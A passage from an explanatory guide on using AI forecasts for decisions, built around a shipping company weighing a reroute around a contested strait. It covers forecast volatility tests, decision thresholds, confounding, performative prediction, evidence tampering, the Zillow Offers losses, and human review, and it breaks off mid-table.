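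This doesn't prove there is a problem. A sound forecaster can have a week of conflicting news, and the two quantities need to match only on average over many series. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a single series would have to move to be convincing evidence of a problem by itself. For a forecast that starts at 22%, their formula gives a total of about 2.25, which a sound series would exceed less than 5% of the time. Reaching that total at the pace of this example would take about 230 daily changes. They regard such limits as cautious, but a week of changes at this pace wouldn't reach even a much lower limit.

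The company can learn more by pooling its series of forecasts. For each change, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂), which is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. For the change from 22% to 31% it is 0.0504. The average over many changes should be close to zero, and a persistently positive average is excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin advise against the test unless the squared changes total at least 3. To reach that total, the company would need to follow about 18 questions that start at 22% until they resolve, and more if several depend on the same dispute.

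The test can't detect every fault, because it gives zero for any change that starts at exactly 50%, even if the change is unjustified. In the example, each change also reversed the one before, so a planner could have guessed the direction of the next. Augenblick and Rabin think that comparing each change with the previous one is probably a better way to catch a forecaster who overreacts and then corrects.

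### Noise, overreaction and underreaction

Excess movement can come from random error in the forecasts. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the errors add 2σ² to the average squared change. The average in the example is about 0.0097, so errors with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points would produce that much movement even if nothing had happened at the strait.

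The company can measure the noise by running the system ten times in one morning on the same articles. If the answers have a standard deviation of about seven points, most of the day-to-day movement in the estimate is probably noise. Averaging ten runs would cut the variance of that noise by a factor of ten, provided the errors are independent. If the ten answers agree but their average still jumps back and forth from day to day, the system may be overreacting to news.

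People overreact too. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could account for. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a habit. But on the betting exchange Betfair, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

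Weak evidence seems to cause much of the trouble. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths. People treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were and gave the strong ones too little weight. Option prices on American shares followed a similar pattern. They moved too much when expiry was months away, but not in the last two weeks, when news was stronger evidence about the outcome. Most daily news about a strait is weak evidence, such as a minister's speech or an unconfirmed report of a patrol boat.

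A system can also adjust its estimate too little. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, compared live prices from 1,438 professional basketball games with a statistical estimate of each team's chance of winning. When that estimate changed by one percentage point in a minute, the price changed by only about 0.64 points, then kept moving in the same direction over the next few minutes. A shipping system with this fault would produce smooth, reassuring estimates, but they would cross the company's threshold late. The company therefore shouldn't reward a supplier simply for steady figures.

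Foster and Stine correct excess volatility by filtering the finished forecasts, without changing the original model. The filter reduces both the forecasts' movement and their average squared error. A manager who smooths the figures by eye has no such guarantee and may remove a real rise.

### What it costs to keep changing the plan

The six forecasts cross the 25% threshold five times, reversing the advice each time. If each change of plan costs the company $0.5 million in lost port slots, overtime and extra fuel, switching alone costs $2.5 million. That is more than the $2 million it would cost to send every ship by the longer route and keep to that plan.

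The 25% threshold suits a plan that the company hasn't yet sent to anyone. Once captains and ports have their instructions, a change is worth making only if it saves more than the $0.5 million it costs. A change saves $80,000 for each percentage point between the forecast and the threshold, so the forecast has to be more than 6.25 points away. If the company had to decide that morning, it should start rerouting above 31.25% and stop below 18.75%.

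Setting the two thresholds further apart can prevent expensive reversals. A manager who reroutes at 32% pays $0.5 million. If the forecast falls to 15% the next day, she may pay another $0.5 million to go back. Waiting a day would have saved her both payments. Economists study such choices as real options, a concept first applied to investments that a firm can't fully undo, such as building a factory. A firm should require stronger evidence before it acts or reverses an action when the estimate is likely to move more or when it can recover less of the cost.

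With thresholds of 35% to start and 15% to stop, the company would have stayed on its usual route all week. But suppose the forecasts had been 22%, 26%, 30%, 34% and 38%, and the strait had then closed. The company would have rerouted on the second morning with a single threshold of 25%, but not until the fifth with a starting threshold of 35%. If each day of delay cuts the share of the loss that rerouting prevents by ten percentage points, the three-day delay would have cost $3 million.

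Since one in eight stand-offs ends in a closure, the wider thresholds would have to save about $3 million over the other seven. That means avoiding six changes of plan, or slightly less than one per stand-off. This estimate leaves out differences in fuel costs. Wide thresholds suit disputes in which the forecast swings often but a closure seldom follows, and they are expensive when danger builds steadily.

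The two thresholds also have a cost while the forecast is between them. At 34%, staying on the usual route costs $0.72 million more in expectation than rerouting, not counting the cost of the change. The company should accept this only if it has a good chance of learning something soon. If the forecast stays at 34% for a week and no news is due, the manager should reroute. If most of the movement in the forecast is noise, averaging more runs is better than widening the gap between the thresholds, because it delays the response to a real rise much less.

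### The value of waiting

On 1 June the company hasn't sent out a plan, so the manager can still choose either route without paying to change plans. Rerouting now would cost an expected $2.6 million. She could instead wait for tonight's talks, then reroute if the forecast rises to 60% or keep the usual route if it falls to 10%.

| Result of the talks | Chance | Choice on 2 June | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
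| Forecast rises to 60% | 0.4 | Reroute | $2m + 0.6 × $2m = $3.2m |
| Forecast falls to 10% | 0.6 | Usual route | 0.1 × $10m = $1.0m |

Waiting therefore costs 0.4 × $3.2 million + 0.6 × $1.0 million, or $1.88 million on average. It saves $0.72 million because in the better case she avoids paying for a longer route she doesn't need.

The saving exists only because the news could change her choice. If the talks could move the forecast only to 26% or 34%, she would reroute either way, and waiting would save nothing. It is therefore more useful to ask how tomorrow's news could change her decision than whether she would welcome more information.

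The calculation also assumes that the strait can't close overnight. At a constant daily risk, a 30% chance of closure over the 30 days of June is about 1.2% a night. If the company waited and the strait closed tonight, it could lose $10 million instead of $4 million, so the expected cost of one night's delay is roughly $70,000, which is small next to $0.72 million. The expected cost would be much higher if the navy on one shore had given ships 24 hours to leave.

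Delay can also make the response less effective, because a ship that has passed the point where the routes divide can't easily turn back. If waiting reduces the share of the loss prevented from 0.8 to some lower figure e, waiting and acting now cost the same when:

0.4 × ($2m + 0.6 × (1 − e) × $10m) + 0.6 × $1.0m = $2.6m

The solution is e = 0.5. If rerouting tomorrow would prevent less than half of the loss, she should reroute today.

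She can get the 60%, the 10% and the 40% chance of failure from the system, although AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. She can quickly check the figures against the martingale property. If the system instead puts the chance of failure at 50%, tomorrow's forecasts average 35% rather than today's 30%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Waiting for talks is easy to limit because they have a date, but waiting for "the situation to become clearer" has no natural end. Each morning it may seem worth waiting one more day, until the ships have passed the turning point and it is too late to choose.

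### Hurricanes and evacuations

Coastal officials face the same problem when a hurricane approaches. An early evacuation may turn out to be unnecessary, while a late one may leave people on the roads when the storm arrives. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) uses historical storm tracks to model how a hurricane might travel. It compares a decision-maker who acts as soon as the current probability justifies it with one who also considers that later forecasts will be more accurate. In the paper's examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, considering this reduced expected costs by up to 8%.

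Waiting saves the shipping company about 28%, but only because the invented talks settle so much in one night. Companies learn less than that on most days, so the hurricane figure is probably a better estimate of what they could gain from timing their decisions well.

Hurricane forecasters issue updates at known hours and have decades of records showing how much their errors shrink as a storm gets closer, so officials can estimate how much they will learn by waiting another six hours. A shipping company watching a dispute over a strait lacks these advantages, because nobody has comparable records for such disputes and a government may hide its intentions until the day it acts.

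The company can still set deadlines the way officials do. Officials start from when dangerous winds could arrive and subtract the hours needed to clear the area. The company can start from when each ship will reach the point where its two routes divide, and subtract the time the manager needs to decide and the captain needs to alter course. A ship that sails on 3 June will have an earlier deadline than one that sails on 20 June, so the company doesn't have to commit the whole fleet on the same day.

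### Shrinking and rolling windows

A forecast can fall steadily without the situation getting any safer. Suppose a system gives a 25% chance that a strait will close within 30 days, and the risk is the same every day. That makes the daily risk about 0.95%. After 15 quiet days, the chance of a closure in the remaining 15 is:

1 − 0.75^(15/30) = 13.4%

The figure has almost halved, although the risk on the sixteenth day is the same as on the first. A sound forecast should behave like this. It is still a martingale, meaning that its expected change is zero, because each day's small chance of a jump to 100% balances the large chance of a slight fall.

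Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election only if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. If he has an even chance of making one in each of three periods, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. Each period without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, 50% and then 100%. His chance rises because he has less time left to make a mistake, not because he has become more careful.

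A manager who sees 13.4% may conclude that the dispute is calming down and send ships back through the strait. But a forecast that ends on 1 July doesn't cover the danger to a ship that reaches the strait on 5 July. The company should choose a forecast window that matches the days when its ships will be exposed. It can also show the average daily risk beside the total, so that managers can tell whether the total fell because of good news or only because fewer days remain in the window.

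Many risk services report a rolling window instead, such as the chance of a closure "in the next 12 months". With a constant daily risk, a rolling 30-day forecast would stay at 25% as long as no closure occurred. This is easier to read, but the event being forecast changes slightly every day. On 1 June it is a closure between 1 and 30 June, and on 2 June it is a closure between 2 June and 1 July.

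The movement test doesn't directly apply to such a series because a rolling forecast can change predictably without any error. Suppose a naval exercise on 10 July would raise the risk. A 30-day forecast should rise when that date enters the window, and this rise could be predicted in May. Foster and Stine make a related point about ordinary time series. Successive forecasts of a quantity's value on one fixed date are a martingale, even if the quantity itself isn't one because it tends to return to its average.

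A company that wants a rolling figure can ask for forecasts over fixed periods and combine them. Suppose the chance of a closure is 25% in June, and 10% in July if the strait stays open through June. The chance over both months is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or 32.5%. Staff can test the June and July forecasts separately for excess movement, and the manager still gets the rolling figure she is used to.

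### How language models update

Studies of language models have found both too much movement and too little, depending on what the model was doing. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the probability a model starts with predicts how that probability will change as the model reasons. They fitted a line through many cases:

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant

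A sound reasoner has an M score of zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model's first opinion becomes more extreme. The researchers call this entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject.

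On forecasting questions, the score averaged 0.037 for each step of reasoning. At that rate, the gap between an estimate that starts at 30% and one that starts at 80% grows by about two percentage points per step. Combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score across all subjects only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, though this doesn't establish that debate solves the problem.

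He and colleagues only tested how models reason over material they already have. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models react to new evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of laboratory experiments, received the results and chose again. Another model read the five models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best recipe.

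All five models overreacted to the results. Their probabilities moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones. Akke and colleagues also showed that noisy measurement can make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. They simulated such an agent, added noise to its probabilities and got a score of −0.035. After they corrected for the noise, the agent scored close to zero, but the language models still overreacted. The same noise can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because it pushes the score in the opposite direction.

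The two results are compatible. A model that rereads the same file may stick too closely to its first estimate, while one that receives new data may give the data too much weight. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a simple case of the second error. GPT-4o first gave a 96% probability to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its estimate dropped to 51%, as if it had made no earlier estimate. A formula that combined the original estimate with the evidence gave 74%.

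Models have also underreacted to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave models a forecasting question, then the same question with a later news article, using 1,613 such pairs. They compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in forecasts on Metaculus. The models often updated in the right direction but by much too little. However, these were small models, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the rules of probability. The Metaculus forecasts are also an imperfect standard, since people can overreact to the same article.

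None of these experiments followed a current commercial forecaster through weeks of news about one event, so a buyer has to measure whether a particular system revises its estimates too much or too little. The experiments do suggest several easy precautions.

Staff can test whether the order of the evidence affects a forecast by shuffling the same articles and running the forecast again. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the chance of a conviction in simulated prosecutions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order shouldn't matter.

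Long conversations are another risk. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models got worse at updating their estimates as games went on. It is probably safer to start a fresh session each morning, with a short record of earlier forecasts, than to continue one conversation for a month.

Objections from staff can also move the figure. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that advice contradicting a model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as an ideal calculation would, compared with 1.1 times for advice that agreed. A manager who tells the system that 30% sounds too high may get a lower figure without supplying any evidence about the strait.

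Staff can also check forecasts for different dates against each other. For example, if the forecast chance of a closure before 15 June rises above the chance of one before 1 July, at least one of the two figures is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats such a contradiction as a chance for a gambler to make a guaranteed profit, and adjusts the forecasts to remove that chance.

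Identical runs can give different results, as they did in the simulated nuclear crises. A change of model is harder to notice. Suppose the old version gives 24% and the new one gives 29% on the same morning with the same articles. The estimate would cross the 25% threshold without any new information about the strait. Staff who don't know that the supplier has changed the model will look for an explanation in the day's headlines and will probably find one. Running the two versions side by side would reveal the difference, and the company should keep using the old one for any event it is already following.

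### An update rule

The company can settle most of this before a crisis, when nobody is tired or anxious to defend yesterday's decision. A rule for the June sailings might read like this:

1. The system forecasts at nine every morning. It also forecasts after any event on a short list, such as a warning shot or an insurer withdrawing cover. Staff may not rerun it because they dislike the answer.
2. Each forecast is the average of ten runs. Staff store all ten, with the version of the model and the articles it read.
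3. If the forecast is more than six points away from the one behind the current plan, the manager receives the new figure and the evidence that moved it. Smaller changes go into the log.
4. Until the company sends out a plan, the threshold is 25%. After that, it starts rerouting at 35% and stops at 15%.
5. The manager may postpone the first decision only for a named piece of news with a date. On 1 June that is the talks, so she commits on 2 June whatever they produce.
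6. No ship changes route after the point where the routes divide, unless its crew is in danger.

The six-point figure in the third item is based on the noise in the forecasts. If single runs have a standard deviation of seven points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.1. Noise alone would produce a difference of more than twice that, or about six points, on only about one morning in twenty. A system with less noise would justify a smaller figure.

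Staff should compare each new forecast with the one the plan was based on, because comparing it with the previous day's would miss a slow rise. A forecast that climbs three points a day goes from 22% to 37% in five days without ever rising six points in a day.

A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, and the manager needs to be able to override it. If the forecast is 33% and a government announces that it will mine the strait at midnight, she shouldn't wait for the nine o'clock run. She should write down her reason when she overrides the rule. If she overrides it every week, either the thresholds are wrong or she doesn't trust them.

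The company can test the thresholds on its stored forecasts from earlier stand-offs. For each pair, such as 35% and 15% or 30% and 20%, staff count the changes of plan and the days of delay before each closure, then estimate the cost of both. With few closures on record, the results will be rough, and staff should treat small differences between pairs as luck. The test will at least show whether changing plans would have cost more than sending the ships the long way round.

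## When the response changes the odds

The shipping company's 25% threshold depends on the unchecked claim that rerouting prevents 80% of the loss from a closure. The obvious check, comparing past months when the company rerouted with months when it didn't, can make a good response look harmful.

### A record that points the wrong way

Suppose the company has 100 months of records and has marked each month as tense or calm. The records include all serious losses, even those that rerouting couldn't prevent, so they don't measure the 80% directly.

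| Condition | Route | Months | Risk of a serious loss | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Longer | 36 | 25% | 9 |
| Tense | Usual | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Calm | Longer | 6 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Calm | Usual | 54 | 4% | 2.16 |

Rerouting halves the risk in both tense and calm months. But if the manager ignores whether months were tense or calm and adds up the rows, rerouting appears to triple the risk, with 9.12 losses in 42 rerouted months (21.7%) and 4.16 losses in the other 58 (7.2%).

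This happens because the company rerouted in 90% of the tense months and only 10% of the calm ones. Tension is a confounder, something that affects both the action and the outcome. The 21.7% is still the right answer for an insurer who knows only that the company rerouted this month and wants to guess the chance of a loss. The manager needs a causal estimate, the probability of a loss if she takes the action. She can get one by weighting the risk in each condition by how common that condition is:

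Longer route: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 2% = 11.2%

Usual route: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 4% = 22.4%

A company deciding whether to reroute in a particular month should use the risk reduction for that month rather than these averages. Suppose a serious loss costs $10 million and the longer route costs $2 million. In a tense month, rerouting cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, which is worth $2.5 million, so the company should reroute. In a calm month, it cuts the risk by only two points, worth $0.2 million, so the company should keep its usual route. If it relied on the average reduction of 11.2 points, worth $1.12 million, it would never reroute, even in tense months.

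The correction works only if the company has recorded everything that affected both its choices and its losses. Perhaps the manager kept the usual route in those four tense months because a port agent had told her privately that the danger was passing. In that case, those months were safer than the other 36, and rerouting does more good than the table suggests. Four months is also very little evidence. If the risk were 25% on both routes, there would be about a 26% chance of two or more losses in four months. A company that follows its system's advice more closely will have even less evidence of what happens when it doesn't.

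### Systems that offer causal estimates

The same problem arises when people ask language models conditional questions. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely a billion-dollar disaster caused by AI was. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced systems by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Its reasoning was that such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would probably pass only after a major shock, which would also make a disaster more likely. Most readers would instead infer from the two figures that the pause itself makes a disaster far more likely. FutureSearch considers the forecast a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question.

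Some proposals for using forecasts in government overlook the difference between how likely a policy is to succeed and how much it helps. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from the American foreign-policy think tank fp21, describes asking forecasters how likely each policy option is to succeed and favouring the one most likely to. But if governments mainly impose sanctions on stubborn opponents, a good forecaster will give sanctions a low chance of success even if they help.

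Conditional forecasts are still useful when the manager doesn't control the condition. She can't decide whether insurers withdraw cover, but she can prepare for what usually happens if they do. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends conditional forecasts for such cases and a separate function for choices the user controls. The guide also treats two nearly identical conditional forecasts as a sign that the condition doesn't affect the outcome. That inference is unsafe if the condition is an action, because the danger that prompts the action can offset its benefit in the forecasts.

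FutureSearch added the separate function after Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten showed the company a draft article about AI forecasters that briefly raised the problem. The function is surprisingly simple, with no diagram of causes or list of variables to adjust for. The user lists the alternatives, and the software instructs the forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision-maker who will choose soon. The forecaster then predicts the outcome under each alternative, allowing for how other people would react.

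FutureSearch says the method needs four conditions: one particular person decides, that person supplies the background, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to undo. The June sailings meet the first three but only partly meet the fourth, because the company can change its plan for $0.5 million until the ships pass the point where the routes divide. A government considering sanctions would probably meet fewer conditions, because many people share the decision and can postpone or reverse it.

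As evidence, FutureSearch points to the record of its underlying forecaster and to reasoning that its staff have read and found sensible. Neither tests whether the causal estimates are right. FutureSearch also says it didn't fix the AI example, and that the forecasts reflect cause and effect only where the four conditions hold. Okumura found that models drop their caution about causes when they give advice, and suggests having one AI agent write the proposal and another audit its causal claims. The two experiments didn't test this arrangement.

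People were studying how one event shifts the odds of another long before these products existed. According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the think tank RAND built grids of such effects by hand in 1966, and the CIA later adopted the method. In February 2026, RAND completed an AI forecaster called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that the system gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The system used no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or outputs.

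An official with that 20% forecast would next want to know how sanctions or diplomacy would change it. RAND's published method of the same name doesn't provide a way to find out. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes breaking scenarios into drivers and signals, turning the signals into forecasting questions, and feeding the answers back into the scenarios. Officials can use these steps to identify which developments to watch, but none of the steps separates the effect of sanctions from the circumstances in which governments impose them. Any claim that such a system can show a policy's effect therefore needs its own evidence, beyond a good record on ordinary forecasts.

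### Scoring an action that nobody took

Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs, as *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs* explains. Forecasters estimate how likely A is if B happens and how likely A is if B doesn't happen. Once B has happened, only the first forecast can be compared with the outcome. *Forecasting the way I think about it* argues that a forecast of a policy's effect with "all else equal" can't be scored at all, because something else always changes.

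Ordinary scoring can even give the misleading answer a better score. For example, suppose two systems both ignore whether a month is tense. One gives the raw figures from the 100 months, 21.7% with rerouting and 7.2% without, and gets a Brier score of 0.110, where lower is better. The other gives the causal averages, 11.2% and 22.4%, and gets 0.128. The first system scores better even though it makes rerouting look dangerous, because the score compares each forecast only with what happened in the months when the company took that action.

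A company can learn more by choosing some of its actions at random. When the forecast is between 23% and 27%, the worse choice costs the shipping company at most $160,000 more on average, so the manager could toss a coin to choose the route, provided no crew is in danger. The result of the toss doesn't depend on tension or on anything the port agent told her, so a large enough difference between the two groups of voyages would have to come from the route.

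But the company would need about 45 tense months on each route to detect a fall in risk from 50% to 25%, with the same error limits as in the test of the 10% forecasts. Since 40 in every 100 months are tense, that would take nearly 19 years, even if the company randomised all of them. It could get a result sooner by pooling data with other shipping lines, or by measuring something more common than a serious loss, such as a two-day delay.

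Comparison groups are cheaper but less reliable. Suppose serious delays affected 12% of the company's voyages before it adopted the system and 9% afterwards, while a competitor's rate rose from 10% to 15%. The company's rate fell by three percentage points and the competitor's rose by five, so the estimated effect is a reduction of eight points. This assumes that the company's rate would also have risen by five points without the system. If the competitor took on riskier cargo that year, the estimate overstates the reduction.

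Another option is to compare months just below the threshold with months just above it. A month with a forecast of 24% is about as dangerous as one with 26%, but the company reroutes only in the second. This works as long as staff don't nudge the forecast over the threshold when they already want to reroute. A firm with several trade routes can also introduce the system on one route each quarter, in random order. The routes still waiting for the system then show what would have happened without it, unless a change on one route affects the others by filling up a shared port.

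### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt studied this effect mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining converges on a stable model if its use changes the data only weakly, but may never converge if the effect is strong.

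A simple case shows why. A service publishes the chance of a dock strike, and employers offer better terms when the figure is high. If it published 0%, a strike would have a 60% chance, and each point added to the published figure lowers the true chance by half a point. Publishing 60% would therefore cut the chance to 30%, and the forecast would be wrong. The only accurate forecast f solves:

f = 60% − 0.5f

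The solution is 40%. A service that first published 60%, and then kept publishing the latest observed rate, would publish 30%, 45% and 37.5% before settling at 40%. If each point in the published forecast lowered the true chance by 1.2 points instead, the forecasts would move further from the accurate figure each time.

An honest forecast also no longer guarantees the best expected Brier score, as it usually would. With the half-point reaction, publishing 42.5% gives the lowest expected score, although the chance of a strike would then be 38.75%. The gain is tiny here (0.239 against 0.240 for the honest forecast). But if the service cares more about preventing strikes than about accuracy, it has a further reason to exaggerate, at least until employers notice.

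Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. The shipping company defines a closure as merchant traffic stopping for at least seven days. Suppose every shipping line reads the same public forecast and reroutes if the probability of closure is above 25%. If the forecast is 15%, ships keep sailing and the forecast may be accurate, but if it is 90%, they all reroute and traffic stops even without an attack. Both forecasts could be well calibrated, so the company should record whether a government or shipowners' caution stopped the traffic.

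Conflict forecasters worry about similar effects. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, whether or not the predictions are right. A crackdown might prevent the uprising or provoke it. Scognamillo also warned that forecasts can draw unwelcome attention to people who have just become vulnerable. When the UN's migration agency predicted that 304,362 people in Somalia would be displaced over three months, it published the forecast with less geographical detail. These precautions are reasonable, but they aren't evidence that a forecast has caused a crackdown.

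### Averted events look like false alarms

Rerouting ships doesn't affect whether the strait closes, so the shipping company can score its closure forecasts normally. Scoring is harder when the response can prevent the event. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance of a strike at each of 20 ports, and the company halves the risk each time by helping to settle the dispute. About six strikes happen instead of 12. The director sees 14 false alarms in 20 warnings and a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. If he cancels the contract, the company will lose the warnings it was acting on and the number of strikes will double.

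Retraining on the results causes a similar problem. The new version forecasts a 30% chance of a strike in disputes of this kind, because its training data include the company's efforts to settle them. If the company intervenes only when the forecast is above 40%, it stops intervening, and the strike rate goes back to 60%. The next retraining raises the forecast again, but only after several strikes that the company could have prevented.

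In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described how models trained on data from pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that made them appear low-risk.

Deleting the cases where somebody intervened also distorts the estimated risk, though it is a fair way to count false alarms. In the shipping company's 100 months, deleting the rerouted ones leaves 58 months with a loss rate of 7.2%. The deleted months were mostly the dangerous ones, so without any rerouting the loss rate across all 100 months would have been 22.4%.

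It is better to store each response with its forecast and to ask the system for two probabilities from the start, one if the company does nothing and one if it intervenes. Staff can also look for evidence that the danger was real, such as a strike vote that passed before the employers improved their offer. They should choose these signs in advance, because otherwise a supplier can describe every quiet month as a disaster averted, and no record could count against the system.

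### When others react to the forecast or tamper with it

A recommendation that suits one company may be bad if every company follows it. Suppose fifty similar shipping lines buy the same forecast of 30% and use the same costs. If they all reroute, fuel and port slots on the longer route become scarce, and the cost of rerouting rises from $2 million each to $2.6 million. That raises the threshold to 32.5%, so rerouting is no longer worthwhile. If the cost rises evenly with the number of lines that reroute, the two routes have the same expected cost when about two-thirds of the lines reroute. A system that advises each customer separately will reroute either all fifty or none. An error in the shared forecast would also affect every customer at once.

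Nobody has documented such a crowd of ships, so this is a theoretical argument. The nearest documented case comes from betting, where Preseen's Theo Summer found that rivals with similar AI tools were competing for the profits he had been making.

An opponent who learns the threshold can exploit it. A government on the strait could make just enough threats to keep the forecast at 26%, which would cost the company $2 million each time and the government almost nothing. Or it could hide its intentions by keeping its ships in port and making no threats until it was ready to act. The company should therefore keep its threshold secret and give more weight to actions that are hard to fake, such as moving minelaying ships, than to speeches. No government is publicly known to have manipulated a shipping company's forecasts this way, but bluffing is common enough that the precaution seems worthwhile.

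Tampering with the evidence may be easier. One report of naval movements raised the 1 June forecast from 12.5% to 30%, so anyone who could plant that report could push the forecast over the company's threshold. If a second outlet copied the story and the system counted the copy as independent evidence, the odds would rise from 3:7 to 9:7, and the forecast would reach 56%.

Jack Rooney, who runs the intelligence firm Aldebaran, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are already making social media less useful for prediction. His firm uses a network of human sources to build its databases. The Soufan Center, which also collects data for conflict forecasting, tries to get undercover access to the group chats of organisations that advocate violence.

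Prediction markets bring a further risk, because people with money on an outcome gain from changing what the public believes about it. Astral Codex Ten mentions gamblers threatening journalists to suppress information that would lose the gamblers a bet, though it calls such cases rare. A system that reads both the newspaper and the market price could count the same lie twice. The company can ask its supplier to trace each important claim to its original source and to rerun the forecast without that claim. If the advice changes without one unconfirmed report, someone should call the port agent to check it before the ships change course.

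### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Zillow Offers, a business in which the people it traded with could choose how to respond to its estimates. Starting in 2018, Zillow bought homes directly from their owners and resold them, which required predicting prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

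An accurate forecast of the average price isn't enough for such a business. Suppose a company values 100 homes at $400,000 each. Half are worth $420,000, and the other half are worth $380,000 because they have damp walls that only their owners know about, so the company has the average right. But if it offers $400,000 for each home, only the owners of the damp homes accept, and it loses $20,000 on every home it buys. A back-test on all 100 homes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the loss depends on which owners accept.

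The danger grows if the market falls after the company has set its offers, because more owners will accept, and the company will buy the most homes when its estimates are furthest above their value. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It lost about $304 million on the programme that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back. Heavy buying might also have raised local prices and fed into later estimates, but this has not been established.

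Zillow announced the closure in November 2021. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 a home before interest, and says the company let go a quarter of its staff. The home-buying business lost $880 million for the year, but Zillow's other businesses made money, so the company as a whole lost $528 million, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results* (2022).

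Zillow's explanation changed within about two weeks. In October it paused buying and blamed a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labour and supplies, according to Associated Press' *Zillow to stop home-flipping amid pricing 'unpredictability'*. In the release announcing the closure, chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). ZDNet also reports that the business would have needed too much capital. These explanations are compatible, because a company with a renovation backlog holds each home for longer, so it has to forecast further ahead and tie up more money.

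Zillow Group later reported in its full-year results that fourth-quarter losses on homes still in stock were smaller than expected. The company's revised prices may have been too pessimistic, although a faster sell-off could also explain the smaller losses. Barton blamed forecasting rather than which offers owners chose to accept, but the published losses don't show how much each contributed.

Some investors dispute Zillow's account of the business and allege in a lawsuit that it misrepresented its pricing model. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Rehearing Denial Spurs High Court Question* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an appeals court refused to reconsider a ruling that lets them sue as a group. Zillow Group (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court. The appeal is about whether the investors can sue as a group, so it won't settle whether Zillow misled them or whether a better pricing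 model would have saved the business.

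## What human review catches and misses

The operations manager has to approve the longer route before any captain gets new instructions. Companies and governments add this step mainly so that a person can catch the system's mistakes. Reviewers catch some, but they also reject good advice. In many experiments, people who could overrule an AI system did worse than the system would have done alone.

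### What a reviewer can add

The manager may have information the system lacks. Suppose the port agent tells her that the naval movements in the news are a rescue exercise. Without the news report, the forecast falls from 30% to 12.5%. The usual route then has an expected cost of $1.25 million and the longer one $2.25 million, so the agent's information could save the company $1 million in expected costs.

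She can also check the costs and priorities. If the factory has stocked up on parts since the board approved the figures in May, a closure may cost the company less than $8.3 million, which would make the usual route cheaper even at 30%. And she can refuse advice that is unlawful or unwise regardless of the figures, such as a route that would keep a crew at sea past its legal working hours.

| What she adds | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
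|---|---|---|---|---|
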